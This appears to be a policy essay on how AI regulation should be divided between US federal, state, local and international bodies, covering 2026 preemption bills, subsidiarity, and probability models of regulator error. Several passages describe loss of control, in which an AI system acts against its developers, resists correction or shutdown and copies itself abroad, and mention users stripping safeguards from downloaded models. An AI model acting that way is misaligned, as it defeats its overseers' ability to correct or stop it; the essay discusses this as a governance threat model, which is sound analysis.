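In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan's office said it would displace a California law that makes AI companies disclose summaries of their training data. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would also have imposed federal duties on large developers. The time limit matters to a localist too, because states could regulate again after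 three years if the federal rules turned out badly.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on July 23, with two other members from each party. Representative Jay Obernolte's office presents it as part of the same framework as the June draft in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). As Broadband Breakfast explains, the bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for organizations and people that use AI, protections for minors and control over their own purchases.

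This is close to the division that the argument from local knowledge supports, in which the federal government regulates how companies build models and the states regulate how people use them. The line will be hard to draw in practice, and the more broadly courts read "developer", the less authority the states will keep. For example, a hospital that adapts a general model to read its own patients' scans is using AI, but a court might decide that it is also developing AI.

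As introduced, the bill sets a ceiling in those three areas, so a state could not add to the federal duties. On November 19, Trahan published an outline calling for "floor preemption" instead, which would override state laws weaker than the federal law but keep those that protect people more.

A federal floor lets states require more of developers if Congress requires too little. But if Congress requires something useless or harmful, no state can remove the requirement. Suppose the federal law prescribes an audit method that misses an important danger. California could add a second audit, but it couldn't drop the first or replace it with a better one unless somebody ruled that the replacement was "more protective". Whoever makes that ruling holds a good deal of central power. A floor is therefore less centralized than a ceiling, but it still allows some federal errors to affect every state.

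By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law preempting state AI rules. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state rules to outlast the election, though they think a federal standard could follow.

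### How far down should decisions go?

American defenders of federalism tend not to argue for moving power below the state level. But California has about 39 million people, more than most countries, so by Taleb's reasoning a rule made in Sacramento is already far from the people it governs.

AI Localism extends AI governance to cities. Verhulst and Sloane note that cities often act because national and global rules have left gaps, and they do not present local rules as a rival to national ones. Local action can be weak, however, and New York City's closeness to its employers did not make up for a badly written law on automated hiring tools. The law requires employers that use these tools to commission yearly bias audits and publish the results. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law lets employers judge for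 themselves whether their tools are covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

Catholic subsidiarity protects families, schools and associations as well as local governments. If a school can decide sensibly whether its pupils may use chatbots, a state ban takes that decision away just as a federal ban would. The principle also obliges higher levels to help lower ones, so threatening to withhold a state's broadband money unless it gives up its AI laws looks like a breach of that duty. A federal office that tested models for states without their own experts would be easier to defend.

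In *AI governance through fractal scaling*, Eglash, Nayebare and colleagues (2024) propose governing different issues at different levels. They put human rights at the global level, arguing that if someone asks an AI system whether education is harmful to women, the answer should be "no" wherever that person lives. They want local control over AI's economic power because they fear that large corporations or authoritarian states would otherwise dictate it and damage democracy. They model this approach on fractal patterns in nature, such as the branching of trees, which let living things flourish at many scales.

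This resembles Taleb's claim that rights generalize and relations do not. But Eglash and colleagues assign more to the global level than Taleb does. A right not to be robbed mostly requires others to leave you alone, while someone has to write a rule about how AI systems must answer questions. Their example about women's education is an easy one, and people who agree on it may disagree about what AI should say on abortion or blasphemy. Whoever settles those questions for the whole world has the sort of power that localists fear. Taleb's dislike of "abstract universalism" suggests he would be wary of such global rules.

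Will Pearson also uses the word "fractal" in a proposal he wrote with the AI model Claude for the Effective Altruism Forum. He suggests that we could learn how to govern existential risks, including AI that does not share human goals, from small experiments in homes and local communities. Taleb's principle counts against this, because if rules that work in a family can ruin a country, we can learn little from a successful household experiment about how to govern a company's most powerful model. Such experiments may still produce ideas worth testing at a larger scale.

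Someone can accept both localism and the precautionary principle and still want much stricter control of AI. Rupert Read, the philosopher who wrote the 2014 precaution paper with Taleb and colleagues, looks forward to a relocalised future and also thinks it insane to leave AI largely unregulated. These positions are consistent if the reason for living locally is to keep damage from spreading, since the same reason supports restraining a technology whose harm might spread everywhere. Read's opinion doesn't establish what Taleb thinks about regulating AI.

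## Does decentralized governance suit AI risks that cross borders?

Many AI harms don't cross borders, and decentralized rules suit those well enough. A harm does cross borders if, when one jurisdiction gets its AI rules badly wrong, its neighbors' good rules don't protect them.

### Which harms can one jurisdiction contain?

Suppose Ohio lets employers use a hiring tool that marks down older applicants. Older job seekers in Ohio suffer, but Michigan can still ban the tool. The same bias can appear in many states if a company sells the tool in each of them, but it doesn't spread from one state to another, and each state can stop it alone. Most state AI laws deal with particular uses like this one. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) report in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace article, that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, most of them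 narrow.

A data center's use of water and power is also mostly a local matter. In The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, David Beier argues that states should keep control over it because their utility commissions and environmental agencies have decades of experience with such problems. But a river or power grid may serve several states, so a data center in one can leave less water or power for the others. Only the states that share the river or grid then need a joint rule.

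AI-assisted cyberattacks are harder to assign to one level of government. A criminal can download a model that a company in one country published, run it in a second country and attack a hospital in a third. The third country's government may have no power over the company or the criminal. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining cheap open models with hacking software that security testers had designed for their own use. One of these tools was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

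Yet the NCSC also said that the attackers weren't exploiting new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. This is good evidence for localists. The attacks cross borders, but a hospital can protect itself from most of them by keeping its software up to date, without waiting for a treaty.

The evidence became less favorable to decentralized governance a week later, when the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, a test with no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC wanted organizations to expose less of their systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours. Each organization can still do this work itself, but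 a clinic with one part-time technician will struggle to do it.

Local defense also fails when everyone relies on the same component. In late November, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that some of its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. If someone found a practical version, even a careful hospital would have no fix to install until experts had designed a replacement. This resembles the danger that Taleb and his co-authors saw in planting the same few crops everywhere.

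Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. If the system copied itself to computers abroad, good rules in those countries would come too late. Nobody knows how likely this is or whether humanity would recover, but of these harms it comes closest to the systemic ruin described in the 2014 precaution paper. The jurisdiction where a developer works may be able to prevent loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California has a power over this risk that Nebraska lacks. But probably no single jurisdiction could contain a system that had already escaped.

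### Fifty regulators or one

A made-up example, not taken from Taleb or other writing on AI policy, shows how much the kind of harm matters. Fifty jurisdictions each decide whether to allow a dangerous AI system. Each has a 1% chance of approving it by mistake, and their mistakes are independent. If the system's failure would spread everywhere, one approval is enough to cause the disaster. The chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%, compared with 1% for a single authority with the same error rate. To match the single authority, each jurisdiction would need an error rate of about 1 in 5,000.

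Now suppose the damage stays in the jurisdiction that approved the system, and count each damaged jurisdiction as a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.5 under either arrangement. But the fifty regulators will almost never all fail together, and the chance that two or more fail is only about 9%. The single authority usually causes no damage, but one time in a hundred it damages all fifty jurisdictions at once.

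Regulators' mistakes are rarely independent. They may all rely on the same safety test or copy the same bill. Colorado's AI law, for instance, came out of a multistate working group, though only Colorado had passed such a law when Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote. If the fifty jurisdictions always make the same mistakes, the chance of a disaster that spreads falls from 39.5% to 1%. If half of each jurisdiction's errors come from a shared source, the chance is about 23%. But when harm stays contained, shared errors remove the main advantage of having fifty regulators.

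The 39.5% figure also applies only if a developer can try every jurisdiction. A developer tied to one place faces one regulator, with a 1% chance of a mistaken approval. A developer that can move will start with the most lenient regulator. If one of the fifty has an error rate of 20%, the chance of at least one mistaken approval rises to 51%. Frontier developers (those building the most capable models) can't move freely because they need scarce staff and enormous data centers, but they can rent computing power in another state.

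### When the strictest state sets the rule

Some developers will follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, as Taleb's minority rule would predict. If a developer won't release a system until all fifty jurisdictions have approved it, a dangerous system is released only if all fifty make the same mistake, which practically never happens if their errors are independent.

The drawback is that safe systems also need approval from all fifty jurisdictions. If each jurisdiction wrongly rejects a safe system 1% of the time, there is a 39.5% chance that at least one will block it. Supporters of preemption worry about this sort of outcome. In testimony for the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer cites President Trump's warning about "lowest common denominator" regulation by one state.

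Congress has stopped this effect before. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law that replaced state labeling rules with a much weaker federal standard. In 1967, Congress overrode other states' car emissions rules but let California seek a waiver, and manufacturers adapted to two standards. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress should restrain an outlier state only if its rule is flawed and likely to become the national standard in practice. In September 2025, they found no AI law that met this test.

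California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI, ahead of Congress. So far these laws look compatible. California requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California carries out its law to affect AI governance worldwide.

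These laws show that states can act while Congress is deadlocked. They are weaker evidence that states can prevent a catastrophe, because they require developers to publish safety plans or report incidents but not to get permission first. The strictest-state effect also depends on developers wanting to sell in the strictest state. A developer that gives its model away can ignore a state where it has no business, and a model could escape control inside the company before it is sold.

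### Should Washington be able to say no?

At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed federal rules that would apply before a model goes on sale. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on the speed of development, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

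David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs but the rules would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses use. Suspicion is reasonable when a company asks for rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. As with state laws, exempting small developers would answer part of the objection. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, because users can download them and remove their safeguards.

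A captured regulator can also be too lenient. In the fifty-jurisdiction example, suppose a captured central authority approves whatever the industry wants. The chance of capture would have to reach about 39% before the single authority became as dangerous as fifty independent ones. That probability is high, but it is conceivable for an agency that depends on a few companies for its information and much of its expertise.

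Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Taleb also prefers lawsuits for most harms, but not for systemic ones. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees with Amodei on this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

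The federal government can act quickly to block an AI model, but it can also act badly. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict access to a model, the first such order to an AI company, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, published in Just Security, calls the government's approach immature and its interventions "ad hoc". Anthropic, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power".

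Amodei's plan would leave the states some protection against federal mistakes. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that a federal law should be mainly a floor, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Suppose a developer needed approval from both the federal government and its home state, each with an independent 1% error rate. Both would mistakenly approve a dangerous system only one time in 10,000. If the industry captured the federal regulator, the state would still stop 99% of dangerous systems. However, about 2% of safe systems would be wrongly rejected, because either regulator could block them.

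When harm can spread, the number of regulators matters less than what each can do alone. Fifty regulators are dangerous if any one of them can allow the release of a system that affects everyone, but two or three are safer than one if each can block the release.

### Three ways to divide the work

Fu and Phillips-Robins start from something like subsidiarity, but add that the level of government that decides must bear the full effects of its policies. Ohio largely bears the effects of its own hiring rules, but California would bear only part of the damage from an escaped AI system. They therefore suggest governing AI development separately from its use, with a stronger federal role in development. They also say that federal agencies can attract technical experts more easily than states can.

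One of their precedents is aviation, where Congress created a federal agency in 1958 after fatal crashes between military and civilian planes flying under separate rules. But they also warn that a single regulator can become a bottleneck, a common complaint about the federal agencies for nuclear power and medicines. Food labeling offers a compromise, since Congress set the rules and let the states enforce but not change them. For AI, this would give developers one standard without leaving enforcement to one agency, which might be captured or lose interest.

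In *AI Federalism*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock (2025) agrees that the federal government should ideally take the lead on frontier development. But he doubts that anyone can draw the whole boundary between federal and state authority in advance, because the right level of government can change as a technology's reach grows, as it did with electricity. In the 1880s, a power station had to be within a few miles of its customers, so cities did most of the regulating. Alternating current carried power much farther, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935, Congress gave a federal agency control of interstate transmission and wholesale sales, but left retail sales to the states.

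Bullock therefore wants Congress to override only narrow kinds of state law, and only after deciding what federal policy should replace them or that no government should regulate that area. He suggests two years as a possible limit. This approach is sensible for mistakes that a country can correct, but riskier for loss of control, because electricity's failures always left a working legislature to amend the law. The federal measures he suggests, such as testing frontier models for national security risks and requiring incident reports, would reduce that danger without settling everything at once.

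New evidence can also change a legislator's mind before a disaster. According to the institute LawAI, Lori Trahan, the Democrat who helped draft the 2026 preemption bill, wrote that the announcement of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the bill.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published a proposal for both courts and legislators. Under its "obstruction doctrine", states may not block access to national markets, hinder a federal response to problems that need national attention, or interfere with national projects such as large infrastructure. In one precedent, the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that limited trains to 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars. A state rule on how to train a model might fail for similar reasons, because a developer can't easily train a different model for each state.

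The doctrine limits what states may do more than it requires the federal government to act. In the Arizona case, the Court held that where the country needs uniformity, regulation must come from a single authority or not at all. Having no regulation may be tolerable for the length of trains, but for an AI system that could escape its developers' control, the same principle would let a court strike down the only safety rule in force while Congress was still debating. The proposal's author describes it as the beginning of a research project, so a later version may deal with this problem.

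### Can overlapping authorities do better?

Polycentric governance gives several independent authorities overlapping powers under some shared rules. The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* defends this arrangement against a more radical kind of decentralization, in which communities affected by AI would govern it and own small models built for particular tasks. The essay questions who would count as a community and argues that activists and professionals would dominate community meetings. Even small models need computing power, common technical standards and someone to settle disputes, and Cosmos doubts that communities could arrange all this by voluntary agreement. These objections are strong against communities with no clear membership but weaker against a state or a city, which already has borders, voters and a budget.

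Cosmos would give most decisions to institutions that already have the relevant knowledge. Oncologists learn how well an AI tool works in cancer care by using it, so their professional bodies should help govern it. A licensing board could refuse to certify unsafe practices, and an insurer could charge doctors more if they ignored professional norms. One reader replied that professionals may call a technology unsafe when their real fear is losing their jobs. Overlapping authorities offer some protection, because an insurer or a hospital has different interests.

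Cosmos takes its model from Elinor Ostrom's work on "nested enterprises", in which local bodies operate within larger ones. In eastern Spain, local associations of farmers share out the water in each canal, while a tribunal that has met weekly for at least five centuries settles disputes between communities. Cosmos accepts that AI also needs a higher level of governance. It thinks that protecting the weights of frontier models (the numbers that make up a trained model) and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities would require coordination by a state or among several states.

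Ostrom also argued that cities, regions and countries should cut carbon emissions in parallel instead of waiting for a global treaty. Cosmos thinks the same reasoning applies to AI, but it fits only some AI risks. Every ton of carbon a city avoids helps a little, even if the next city does nothing, and better cyber defenses work in much the same way. But if one jurisdiction out of fifty is careless about loss of control, the other forty-nine may gain almost nothing from being careful, so overlapping authorities help only if they can reach the careless developer in that jurisdiction.

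### The gap above the nation

Even a strong US federal authority would be only one of several national regulators. Suppose five countries, including the United States, could each train a dangerous system, and each had an independent 1% chance of approving one. The chance that at least one country would approve a dangerous system would be 4.9%. If the United States never made a mistake, the chance would still be 3.9%.

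No world government exists to close this gap. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the idea. But the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that the hard part is getting rival states to commit to a shared institution, especially if they would have to share data and might lose a competitive advantage. A world regulator would also have the same weakness as any other single authority, but on a global scale.

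Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Such controls let one country slow developers abroad without their government's consent, though they may make that government less willing to cooperate. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither country has to give up any power to use it, and an early warning could help contain a harm that had begun to spread. But a hotline can't stop either government from approving a dangerous system.
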